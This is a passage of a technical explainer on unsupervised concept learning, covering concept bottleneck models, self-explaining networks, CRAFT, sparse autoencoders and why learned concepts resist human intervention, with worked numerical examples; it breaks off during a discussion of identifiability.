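# Unsupervised concept learning and why learned concepts resist intervention

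## What is a learned concept, and what does it mean to intervene on one?

Unsupervised concept learning is training a machine-learning system to learn concepts from data without anyone labelling them. A concept, in this literature, is a property of an input that a person could name and that a model represents, such as a striped wing in a photograph or a formal tone in a paragraph. Researchers build learned concepts into image classifiers and also extract them from language models that are already trained. The appeal is that people could use the concepts to control the model. If a model computes its answer from concepts, a person who disagrees with one of them should be able to intervene by changing it and get a correspondingly different answer. This often fails with concepts that a model learned on its own. The reasons are easier to see by comparison with a kind of model in which interventions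 mostly work.

### Correcting a labelled concept

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts concepts, then uses them to predict its answer. Versions of the idea existed in face and animal recognition by 2009. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived it for deep neural networks and presented the ability to correct concepts by hand as a main reason to use it. In their design, one network, g, turns the input x (a photograph) into a list of concept values c, and a second network, f, turns that list into the answer y (a species). The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives only the list, so the photograph can affect the answer only through the concepts.

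Training needs triples: an input, its concept labels and the right answer. The joint version of the model trains both networks at once, by minimising a single sum:

task loss of f(g(x)) against y + λ × concept loss of g(x) against c

A loss measures error, and λ sets how heavily errors on concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and nothing in its training pushes the middle layer to match people's concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained g and f separately, with f learning from the true concept labels instead of g's predictions. This "independent" version did slightly worse without intervention and best when a person replaced every predicted concept with the truth, as expected, since f was trained only on true values.

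The experiments used two datasets. One holds 36,369 knee X-rays, where the concepts are ten findings such as bone spurs and the model predicts a grade of osteoarthritis. The other, CUB, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

Here is how a correction works on a bird. Suppose a CBM has to choose between the red-winged blackbird and Brewer's blackbird, and f just adds up weighted concept values. The photograph shows a red-winged blackbird with its red shoulder patch in deep shade, and g gives the patch a value of only 0.1. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

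| Concept | Value from g | Value after correction | Weight for red-winged | Weight for Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black body | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Red shoulder patch | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4 | −2 |
| Pointed bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

With the values from g, the red-winged blackbird scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.1 and Brewer's blackbird scores 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.4, so the model predicts "Brewer's blackbird". A birdwatcher who recognises the red patch can correct this without knowing the species. She sets the patch's value to 1 and runs f again. The red-winged blackbird now scores 5.7 and Brewer's blackbird 0.6, so the model predicts the right species.

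On the real data, correcting two findings per knee X-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. Later designs gain more from each correction. In Park (2026), *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, five corrections per bird photograph bring accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a basic CBM that passes along plain yes-or-no concepts. The basic model changes only the corrected concept. Park's model holds a set of typical concept profiles, and each correction shifts weight towards the profiles that agree with it, so confirming a black crown also raises the predicted probability of a black throat.

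The bird figures are somewhat inflated. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, and Park prepared the data the same way. The simulated expert therefore never makes a mistake, and no bird's labels differ from those of its species.

Such a correction changes a value inside the model and doesn't imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but if the two are correlated, correcting the model's value for swelling can still make its predicted arthritis grade more accurate.

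Setting a value while the model runs is an intervention. It lasts only for that run, so the model may misclassify the next blackbird in the shade too. A model edit is a lasting change to the model's weights or structure. For instance, raising the weight on the shoulder patch from 4 to 5 would affect every later photograph. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) does something similar, using vision-language models to adjust a classifier's final weights and correct its errors. The literature uses these terms loosely, and some papers apply "model editing" to a correction that lasts for a single image.

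Debugging is the wider task of finding why a model keeps making a certain kind of mistake and removing the cause. To create such a fault, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary classifier misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and a joint CBM misclassified 48.2%. Correcting one photograph at a time would not fix this fault. Someone has to discover that the backgrounds are responsible, perhaps by using interventions as experiments, and then edit or retrain the model so that it stops relying on them.

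### Activations and directions

Most neural networks have no layer of named concepts to correct. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it. The numbers at an inner layer for a given input are called that input's activations. If the layer has 512 of them, they specify a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map.

A direction in that space is another list of the same length, and it describes a way of moving the point. Much work on concepts assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that the further an input's activations lie along the "striped" direction, the more strongly the model represents stripes. Suppose a layer has only two activations, (2, 1), and the striped direction is (0.6, 0.8). We measure how far the point lies along the direction by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, which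 gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To make the input "more striped", we add three times the direction. The activations become (3.8, 3.4), and the sum rises to 5. If another concept lies along (1, 0), its value also rises, from 2 to 3.8, even though we only meant to change stripes.

Reading a concept from activations is therefore easier than changing it. A common way to read concepts is with a probe, a small model trained to predict labelled concepts from activations. On the bird data, probes on an ordinary classifier got about 9% of concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the CBM. Koh and colleagues added that even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to alter the activations to change only one concept.

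*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) offers a way round this. A person specifies the concept values that an input should have. An algorithm then searches for activations that satisfy the probe while staying as close as possible to the original ones, and the remaining layers compute a new answer from them. In the paper's example, a model mistakes a photograph of a grizzly bear for an otter until a person changes the values of concepts such as "fierce" and "timid". The method is intended for people like doctors, who handle one patient at a time and could enter what they see on a chest X-ray. It works on a network that has already been trained and needs only a small set of labelled examples, but people still have to choose the concepts.

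### Concepts without labels

Both a CBM and a probe contain a concept encoder, which turns an input or its activations into a list of concept values. Each entry in the list is a unit (papers also write "feature" or "latent"). In supervised concept learning, people decide what each unit should stand for and supply labels to match. In unsupervised concept learning, the encoder gets no concept labels, and training determines what each unit stands for.

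*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) trains an image classifier of this type on photographs and species names, with no descriptions of wings or beaks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained with even less information. It takes the activations of an already trained model and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each SAE unit has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the activations when it is active, so intervening on the unit changes how much of that vector is added. Doing this while a language model generates text is called steering.

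In a middle-ground approach, a language model writes the list of concepts and an image–text model such as CLIP fills in the labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) counts this as supervised learning with less human effort, which is reasonable because something outside the classifier still determines what each unit should mean.

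One reason to learn concepts without labels is that labelling is expensive. A task with a hundred concepts costs a hundred times as much to label as a task with one, and for knee X-rays the labellers have to be radiologists. The original bird data has 312 attributes for each photograph, or about 3.7 million entries in total, yet each entry came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds. Some called a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes after their majority vote.

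The other reason is that a list drawn up in advance can leave out something that matters. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested this with pictures of fictional robots, whose type depends on their body parts. An ordinary network with no concept layer classified 88% of them correctly. A CBM with the right list of concepts started at 84.5% and reached 92.0% when every concept was set to its true value. The researchers then used the list that annotators would have compiled from a limited sample of robots, which covered six of the ten kinds of foot. Even after they corrected every concept on that list, the CBM reached only 85.7%. Four in ten of the test robots had kinds of feet that were missing from the list, and these could not be corrected because the CBM had no units for them.

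*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan et al., 2024) points out another problem with lists, which is that there is no guarantee a model can detect the concepts people specify for it, even if the model is as capable as CLIP. The paper reverses the order by first using an SAE to find the concepts the model has already learned, then naming them. This is an advantage for debugging, because the fault may well lie in something nobody would have thought to list.

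### What an intervention needs

The blackbird example worked because three things were true at once, and any intervention depends on the same three:

1. **Meaning.** The person knows what the unit stands for.
2. **Value.** The person knows which value is right for this input.
3. **Response.** The output changes in the way that the unit's meaning implies.

These three conditions organise everything that follows.

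Supervision gives each unit a meaning and a correct value. A unit stands for "red shoulder patch" because it was trained on labels for whether each bird has one, and anyone who can tell whether the bird in a new photograph has one knows the right value. Even so, the unit's meaning is open to some doubt. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given value, and found that the unit for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. They acknowledge that this result may come from a flaw in the maps.

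Labelling concepts does not ensure that a model responds well when someone corrects them. When Koh and colleagues set λ very low in one of their X-ray models, putting in the true concept values made its grades slightly worse. The harm was clearer in the robot example, where correcting every concept to its true value lowered the accuracy of a CBM labelled by CLIP instead of people from 71.9% to 53.6%. This happened because f relied on extra information carried by the predicted values, a problem usually called leakage. Laguna and colleagues measure a model's response as intervenability, the average amount by which intervening reduces the prediction error. Measured by accuracy, that CBM's intervenability would be negative.

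Without labels, none of the three conditions is guaranteed. The units have no names, and there can be thousands of them. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of concept bottleneck models, includes unsupervised ones with 4,741, 6,144 and 8,192 units, compared with 112 in the labelled bird model. An SAE can have more than 100,000, too many to check by hand.

Knowing a unit's name may not be enough to determine its correct value either. De Santis and colleagues show their classifier recognising a dark-eyed junco, a small North American sparrow, mainly from two units, which they interpret as "eyes/beak" and "wings". Every bird in the dataset has eyes, a beak and wings, so if the model mistakes a junco for something else, it is hard to say what a person should set those units to.

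The researchers acknowledge that helpful corrections are "non-trivial" in the unsupervised setting. They instead switched units at random and checked that accuracy fell. It fell steeply on most of their datasets, so the answers do depend on the units. But random switching cannot show whether a person could use those units to correct a wrong answer.

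## How does a concept encoder find concepts without labels?

The bird classifier of De Santis and colleagues learned a unit for wings without concept labels. In this kind of training, a unit comes to represent whatever lowers the training loss, so its meaning depends on what the loss measures. Some researchers train the concept encoder and the classifier together, so the model learns concepts as it learns its task. Others break down the activations of an already trained model into concepts.

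### Learning concepts along with the task

Sinha and Zhang trace unsupervised concept learning back to the self-explaining neural network (SENN). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced it in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, taking linear regression as their starting point. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each input contributed. But fixed weights on pixels are too simple for photographs. SENN replaces the pixels with learned concepts and lets the weights vary from one image to the next. It computes an answer in three steps:

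1. A concept encoder, h, turns the image x into a short list of concept values, h₁(x) to hₖ(x).
2. A second network, θ, computes a relevance score for each concept from the same image.
3. The model multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results: f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

When there are several classes, each class has its own set of scores. In a SENN trained on handwritten digits, one concept seems to correspond to diagonal strokes, which are most common in 7s.

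The weak point of the design is θ. It is a deep network in its own right, so it could do all the work. Even if the encoder gave every image a value of 1 for every concept, the scores alone could add up to the right answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discourage this with a penalty that ties the scores to the model's behaviour. When a small change to the image alters the concept values, the output should change by about as much as the scores imply. In symbols, training shrinks

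‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

where ∇f(x) is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel, and J(x) is the rate at which each concept value changes with each pixel. If the concept values never changed, J(x) would be zero, and any change in the output would incur the penalty.

The full loss adds this penalty to the error on the answer and the error a decoder makes when it reconstructs the image from the concept values alone. A sparsity setting keeps the number of concepts per image low. The researchers interpret the concepts only after training, by looking at the images with the highest value for each one.

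On handwritten digits, SENN reached 99.0% accuracy, against 99.1% for the same network without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 78.6%, and the concepts it learned were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. It misclassified one deer as a ship, apparently because a blue background counted against "deer". Correcting the concept would not help here, because the background was blue and the unit's value was already right. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) describes the early versions as lacking accuracy and hard to apply widely, and presents a successor that links each class to about five features.

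*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents BotCL, a model that locates each concept in the image. BotCL learns one vector per concept and compares it with every patch of the image to map where the concept appears, using a form of slot attention. It then adds up each map, squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1, and computes the answer from these values with a single linear layer. *DDxBasis* (2026) builds on this approach, using slot attention to find concepts in medical images without annotations.

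Redrawing the image makes sense for digits, because a 7 nearly always has its corner in the same place. Fifty concept values can't specify a photograph of a bird in a tree, so for photographs BotCL uses a contrastive loss instead, which is low when images of the same class have similar concept values and images of different classes have dissimilar ones. Two smaller penalties push the regions that activate one unit to look alike and the regions for different units to look different. With the contrastive loss, BotCL classified 74.0% of the birds in CUB correctly, compared with 69.3% when it had to redraw them. The gain comes from class labels, though, since the contrastive loss uses them to decide which images belong together and so in effect rewards BotCL a second time for telling the classes apart.

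To check BotCL's concepts, Wang and colleagues made pictures whose class depends on the combination of five known shapes. BotCL's units detected the shapes, but a single unit usually covered several of them. The researchers concluded that the choice of concepts "may be highly arbitrary", because different sets of concepts can classify about equally well.

### The Learnable Concept-Based Model

A BotCL unit passes a single number to the classifier. De Santis and colleagues blame this for the accuracy that such models lose when they have few concepts. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) keeps a yes-or-no value for each concept but attaches a longer description to it. For one photograph, the model works as follows:

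1. A pretrained network, whose weights stay fixed, turns the photograph into activations.
2. For each unit j, a small network turns those activations into an embedding **c**ⱼ, a list of 128 numbers.
3. Each unit also has a prototype **t**ⱼ, a learned list of the same length that serves as a reference for the concept. The model multiplies the embedding and the prototype entry by entry, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability πⱼ between 0 and 1.
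4. The model draws the unit's value at random, getting 1 with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli variable.
5. For each class, another network computes a weight for the unit from its embedding. The class score is the sum of these weights over the units whose value is 1.

Unusually, LCBM's weights can change from one photograph to another, depending on the embedding. In the blackbird example, the red shoulder patch always counted for 4 towards "red-winged blackbird", but in LCBM it could count for 4 in one photograph and 1 in another. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a "vehicle" concept whose embedding also records colour and size. The final sum is still easy to read for any single photograph, since it shows how much each unit contributed.

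The classifier receives much more information than the yes-or-no values contain. With six of 30 units active, it receives six embeddings, or 768 numbers. A ResNet-18, one of the standard networks in these experiments, has only 512 activations at the layer the concepts come from. The embeddings help LCBM stay accurate with few concepts, but they also make leakage possible.

LCBM's training objective comes from treating the concepts as hidden causes of both the photograph and its label. If someone had recorded the concepts, training could simply maximise the probability of the photographs, labels and concepts together. Since nobody did, the model would have to add up that probability over every possible combination of concepts, which is infeasible. It maximises a lower bound instead, a standard technique called variational inference. The bound has three terms:

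E[log p(x | c)] + E[log p(y | c)] − KL(q(c | x) ‖ p(c))

Here x is the photograph, y its label and c the concepts, and E means an average over the random draws.

- **log p(x | c)** is high when a decoder can redraw the photograph from the embeddings of the active units. This rewards concepts that preserve what is in the image.
- **log p(y | c)** is high when the classifier gives the right label a high probability. This rewards concepts that help with the task.
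- **KL(q(c | x) ‖ p(c))** measures how far the encoder's probabilities, q, are from a prior, p, which the researchers set in advance. The prior says how often a unit should be active, for example 20% of the time.

LCBM averages a concept's probabilities over the batch before comparing them with the prior, which avoids penalizing an encoder for being confident and correct. Suppose the prior for "wing" is 0.2 and two of the ten photographs in a batch show a wing. If the penalty applied to each photograph separately, an encoder that gave the right probabilities, 1 for the two photographs with wings and 0 for the other eight, would incur an average penalty of about 0.5 per photograph. The penalty would be zero only if the encoder gave a probability of 0.2 for all ten. With batch averaging, the confident encoder's average is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.2, so its penalty is zero. An encoder that gives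 0.2 every time also has a penalty of zero, so the batch-level prior permits confident units, but the other two terms have to make them informative.

De Santis and colleagues call their three terms representativity, completeness and alignment, meaning alignment with human concepts. The third name overstates what the term does, because the prior specifies only how often a unit is active. On-off units may well be easier for people to understand, but a unit for wings and a unit for white backgrounds fit the prior equally well if each is active in a fifth of the photographs. One of the 20 units that LCBM learned on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, does group objects on white backgrounds. LCBM's units still match human labels better than its rivals' units do, but any such match results from training, and the loss does not measure it.

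### Extracting concepts from a trained model

Training the encoder with the classifier shapes the concepts and the task together, which is no use to someone who wants to understand a model that already exists. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start from a finished image classifier and factorise its activations. To study the class "chain saw", they collect the images that the model puts in that class, including any it puts there by mistake. They cut the images into crops, run the crops through the network and stack the activations into a table, A, with one row per crop. Then they look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

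A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative number in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, represented as a direction in activation space. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains, which might be 2 parts "saw blade" and 0.5 parts "tree trunk". Because no entry in W or U is negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, and the method tends to break images into parts that people recognise. For chainsaws, it found what look like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

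CRAFT encodes a new image without training an encoder network. It keeps W fixed and searches for the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the image's activations. If a concept looks like a jumble, the researchers split it into narrower concepts by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer. When they showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original concept or with the narrower one, about three in four chose the narrower one.

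A classifier may barely use a concept that people recognise. Fel and colleagues test this by multiplying the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, feeding the altered activations through the rest of the network, and measuring how much of the variation in the output is due to each concept. This is already a form of intervention, but it measures only how much the output changes, not whether the change fits the concept's name.

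The concepts can help with debugging. When a classifier labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, CRAFT traced the mistake to concepts that resembled dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow. In a larger test, volunteers studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted how it would label new images. For a model that distinguished huskies from wolves, volunteers who had seen CRAFT's concepts predicted correctly 95.5% of the time by the last session, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no explanation. But for a model that distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, volunteers who had seen the concepts did worse than those who had seen no explanation, at 49.4% compared with 58.8%.

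Factorising activations in this way is an example of dictionary learning, in which the directions form a dictionary and each input gets a short recipe, or code, for combining them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the extraction step of CRAFT and earlier methods as this one problem. The methods differ in the restrictions they place on the code and the dictionary:

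| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each input uses exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis | All concept directions are at right angles |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative numbers in the code or the directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained encoder computes the code, and few entries are above zero |

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the idea to supervised CBMs, which also combine a set of directions in non-negative amounts but learn those directions from human labels instead of from the activations alone. A concept therefore has much the same mathematical form with or without labels, and that form is little evidence of whether a person would recognise the concept.

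### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites a model's activations, x, in two steps:

- **Encoder:** z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- **Decoder:** x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activations by a table of weights, adds a bias to each result and applies an activation function, σ, that sets most entries to zero. The output, z, is the code, a list with one value per unit. The decoder multiplies each unit's value by that unit's decoder direction (a column of W_dec), sums the results and adds its own bias. This gives x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations.

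An SAE has far more units than the layer has activations because of a hypothesis called superposition, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?*. A language model deals with more concepts than its layers have dimensions, so it would have to represent many of them with directions that are not at right angles. A single activation then responds to several unrelated concepts. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions might separate these concepts, provided that only a few are present at once.

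This example SAE is small enough to work through by hand. The layer has two activations, and the SAE has three units with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). To keep the sums simple, the encoder uses the same three directions and every bias is zero. For one word in a text, the activations are x = (1.3, 1.6).

The encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction, which gives 1.3 for unit 1, 1.6 for unit 2 and 1.3 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.06 for unit 3. If the activation function keeps only the largest value, the code is z = (0, 0, 2.06).

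The decoder multiplies unit 3's direction by 2.06, which gives x̂ = (1.236, 1.648). This is close to the original, with a squared error of (1.3 − 1.236)² + (1.6 − 1.648)², or about 0.0064.

A different code, (1.3, 1.6, 0), would reproduce the activations exactly but would need two active units. To choose between such codes, training uses a loss that puts a price on each active unit:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active units)

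If λ is 0.1, the code with one unit has a loss of 0.0064 + 0.1 = 0.1064, and the code with two units has a loss of 0.2, so one unit is better. If λ is 0.005, the losses are 0.0114 and 0.01, so two units are better. Whether this word contains one concept or two therefore depends on the researcher's choice of λ. Both codes are reasonable descriptions of the same activations, and the loss has no term for the word's meaning.

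Much of the research on training SAEs concerns the activation function. The original choice was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. In the tiny SAE all three values are positive, so ReLU keeps them all and the reconstruction comes out about twice as large as it should be. Lowering every bias to −1.6 silences units 1 and 2, but it also cuts unit 3 from 2.06 to 0.46:

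| Activation function | Code | Reconstruction of (1.3, 1.6) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, biases 0 | (1.3, 1.6, 2.06) | (2.54, 3.25) | 4.24 |
| ReLU, biases −1.6 | (0, 0, 0.46) | (0.28, 0.37) | 2.57 |
| TopK, keeping 1 | (0, 0, 2.06) | (1.24, 1.65) | 0.006 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.8 | (0, 0, 2.06) | (1.24, 1.65) | 0.006 |

A trained encoder would have better weights than these, but *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes the same conflict in real SAEs. With ReLU, the bias that keeps a unit at zero when its concept is absent also lowers the unit's value when the concept is present.

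The usual sparsity penalty for ReLU makes the shrinkage worse. Training follows gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights lowers the loss, and a count of active units provides no gradient. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the values in z, known as the L1 penalty, which falls whenever the values get smaller, even if the same number of units stays active. Training could halve every value and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this rescaling by fixing the length of the directions.

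*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Since k fixes the number of active units, the loss needs no sparsity penalty and only measures reconstruction error. The drawback is that every input gets the same number of active units, however simple or complicated it is.

JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold and sets values below it to zero, leaving higher values unchanged, so the number of active units can vary between inputs. The loss counts active units, as in the tiny example. To get around the missing gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use inputs whose values lie very close to a threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if that threshold moved slightly. On Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, their SAEs with about 131,000 units reconstructed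 activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Randomly chosen units from both kinds were about equally easy to interpret in human and automated evaluations.

In large SAEs, many units go dead, meaning they stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units died without countermeasures. To prevent this, they start the encoder with the same directions as the decoder, as in the tiny example, and add a loss term that uses the dead units to reconstruct what the others missed. In their largest SAE, which has 16 million units and reads activations from GPT-4, only 7% were dead. Even this SAE lost a good deal of information. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions instead of the real activations, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

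People who intervene on an SAE usually avoid this loss. Jørgensen and Hansen first record the part of the activations that the reconstruction misses, x − x̂. They then set the chosen unit to a new value, decode, and add the missing part back, so only the chosen unit's contribution changes.

Each unit therefore has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds. Jørgensen and Hansen take the decoder direction as the concept, because the encoder weights may also reflect other things, such as signals that have to be cancelled out to detect the concept. Naming a unit after the texts that activate it describes the encoder's behaviour, whereas an intervention uses the decoder direction.

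### Putting a classifier on top of extracted concepts

Concepts extracted from a finished model can also become the middle layer of a new one. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) do this in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, the published version of their 2024 paper. They call the result an unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM), and build it in four steps:

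1. They take a trained image classifier and use CRAFT to extract a dictionary of concepts from its last inner layer.
2. For each image, they score every concept by the cosine similarity between its direction and the image's activations. The score is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. A selector keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Versions with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all work, and TopK did best overall.
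4. A linear layer computes the answer from the scores that remain. Training penalises its weights so that each class depends on few concepts.

The selector is the main novelty. Cosine similarities are almost never exactly zero, so without a selector nearly every concept has some influence on every answer. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a UCBM with 3,000 concepts used all of them for each image without a selector, and 42 with the TopK selector. That is still a lot to check by hand, but far fewer than the 4,238 that an earlier method, Label-free CBM, used per image.

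Schrodi and colleagues also checked that the scores respond to what is in the picture. When they removed the blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, the blade concept's score fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. The remaining score suggests that the unit also responds to the rest of the chainsaw, or to the setting.

### What learned concepts cost in accuracy

In most published comparisons, using learned concepts makes a model only slightly worse at its task. The table compares each model with a "black box", an ordinary network without a concept layer. The totals for UCBM's concepts come from Schrodi and colleagues' earlier version.

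| Model | Dataset | Units | Accuracy | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | CUB (200 bird species) | 50 | 74.0% | 73.1% |
| BotCL | ImageNet (first 200 classes) | 50 | 79.5% | 78.6% |
| LCBM | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 15 | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| LCBM | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20 | 57.9% | 59.5% |
| LCBM | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 30 | 57.8% | 57.6% |
| LCBM | Skin lesions (4 classes) | 14 | 81.8% | 82.2% |
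| LCBM | CUB | 112 | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| UCBM | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 3,000 | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| UCBM | CUB | 200 | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| UCBM | Places-365 (365 kinds of scene) | 1,825 | 51.2% | 53.7% |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because each team trained its network differently. The three black boxes for CUB range from 68.0% to 76.7%. De Santis and colleagues write that LCBM always comes within one or two points of the black box, but the gap in their CUB results is more than seven points. With a stronger pretrained network, a vision transformer, the gap shrinks to 0.6 points.

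BotCL's good results also depend on the numbers of classes and concepts. Wang and colleagues report that it performs worse than the black box when there are more than 200 classes, and that training tends to fail when there are many concepts. When De Santis and colleagues gave it only 30 units on Tiny ImageNet, it reached 33.6%, compared with 38.2% for SENN and 57.8% for LCBM.

High accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. Schrodi and colleagues replaced their extracted concepts with random directions and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was still good when many concepts could be active at once, because enough random directions together capture most of the information in the activations. When the selector allowed only a few concepts per image, accuracy dropped quickly with random directions but held up with the extracted concepts. Accuracy is therefore a better test of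 the concepts when few can be active, although it still shows only that they are useful to the classifier, not that a person would recognise them.

### What the training objectives leave out

The losses for these encoders reward predicting the label, reconstructing the image or its activations, and using few concepts at a time. BotCL adds terms for consistency and distinctness, and SENN adds one for stability. Gao and colleagues write that better reconstruction and sparsity are "not the ultimate objective". They point out that an SAE with unlimited units could give every possible activation vector its own unit. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active unit at a time, but it would not explain anything.

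No term in the loss measures whether a unit matches a human concept, and the loss is sometimes lower for a unit that doesn't. Suppose every red-winged blackbird in the training photographs sits among reeds and no other bird does. An SAE could use one unit for the red shoulder patch and another for the reeds, or a single unit whose decoder direction is the sum of the two. If patch and reeds always appear in the same proportions, both versions reconstruct the activations equally well, but the merged version has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses one active unit instead of two. Merging doesn't reduce classification accuracy either, since the merged unit identifies the species perfectly. But a birdwatcher who turns the unit up because she sees a red patch also adds reeds.

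No loss term measures whether the output responds predictably when someone changes a unit. SENN's penalty comes closest, since it makes the output follow the concept values as the relevance scores imply. But it covers only small changes around real images, whereas a correction may switch a concept from absent to present.

Some training methods may make it harder for a person to correct the model. During training, LCBM randomly samples whether each unit is on, so a unit occasionally comes on when the encoder gave it a low probability. The loss still compares the model's answer with the original label, which pushes the classifier to give the same answer despite the change. Schrodi and colleagues found that early UCBMs relied too heavily on single concepts, so they switched concepts off at random during training to spread each decision over more of them. This makes the classifier more robust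 when the encoder misses a concept, but correcting that concept may then barely change the answer.

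## Would the same data give the same concepts again?

Two encoders often fit the same data equally well but divide it into different concepts. An instruction such as "set the first concept to zero" then produces a different edit in each. If training led to the same concepts every time, people could study them once and learn how to use them, even if the training loss had no term for human concepts.

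### Two descriptions of the same data

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one representing the size of the bird in a photograph and the other the brightness of the photograph. Across a large collection of bird photographs, the two are independent, and each has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A photograph at (2, 0) has average brightness and shows a bird two standard deviations larger than average.

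An encoder could use size and brightness as its two concepts, or it could rotate those axes by 45 degrees. The first axis would then run along (0.71, 0.71), which a person might name "large and bright", and the second along (−0.71, 0.71), which they might name "small and bright". Our photograph has the values 1.41 and −1.41 on these axes. Multiplying each value by its direction and adding the results gives (2, 0) again, so the rotated encoder loses no information.

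Now a person sets the first concept to zero and leaves the second alone:

| Concepts | Values for the photograph | Values after the edit | Resulting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size; brightness | 2; 0 | 0; 0 | (0, 0) |
| Large and bright; small and bright | 1.41; −1.41 | 0; −1.41 | (1, −1) |

With the original axes, the bird shrinks to average size and the light stays the same. With the rotated axes, the bird is still larger than average and the picture gets darker.

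We can't tell from the data which description is right. The probability density at a point (z₁, z₂) is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so the points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Whatever the angle, the rotated concepts are still independent and standard normal, and they still reconstruct every photograph exactly. More photographs wouldn't help, because they would only add points to the same cloud.

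Concepts are identifiable when the data and the assumptions allow only one set of them, up to order and scale. Changes in order and scale matter little, because a person can still find and use the unit for size if it comes second in the list or measures size in centimetres. A rotation is a more serious problem because it mixes different concepts within a unit.

### The impossibility theorem

The round cloud is a special case. If size and brightness were each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the points would fill a square, and rotating the axes would make the concepts depend on each other. A photograph with the highest possible value for "large and bright" must be at the corner (1, 1), where "small and bright" can take only one value. An algorithm that searches for independent concepts could therefore find the original axes. Independent component analysis, a classical statistical method, works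 this way, but it requires that the activations be a linear function of the concepts and that at most one concept be normally distributed.

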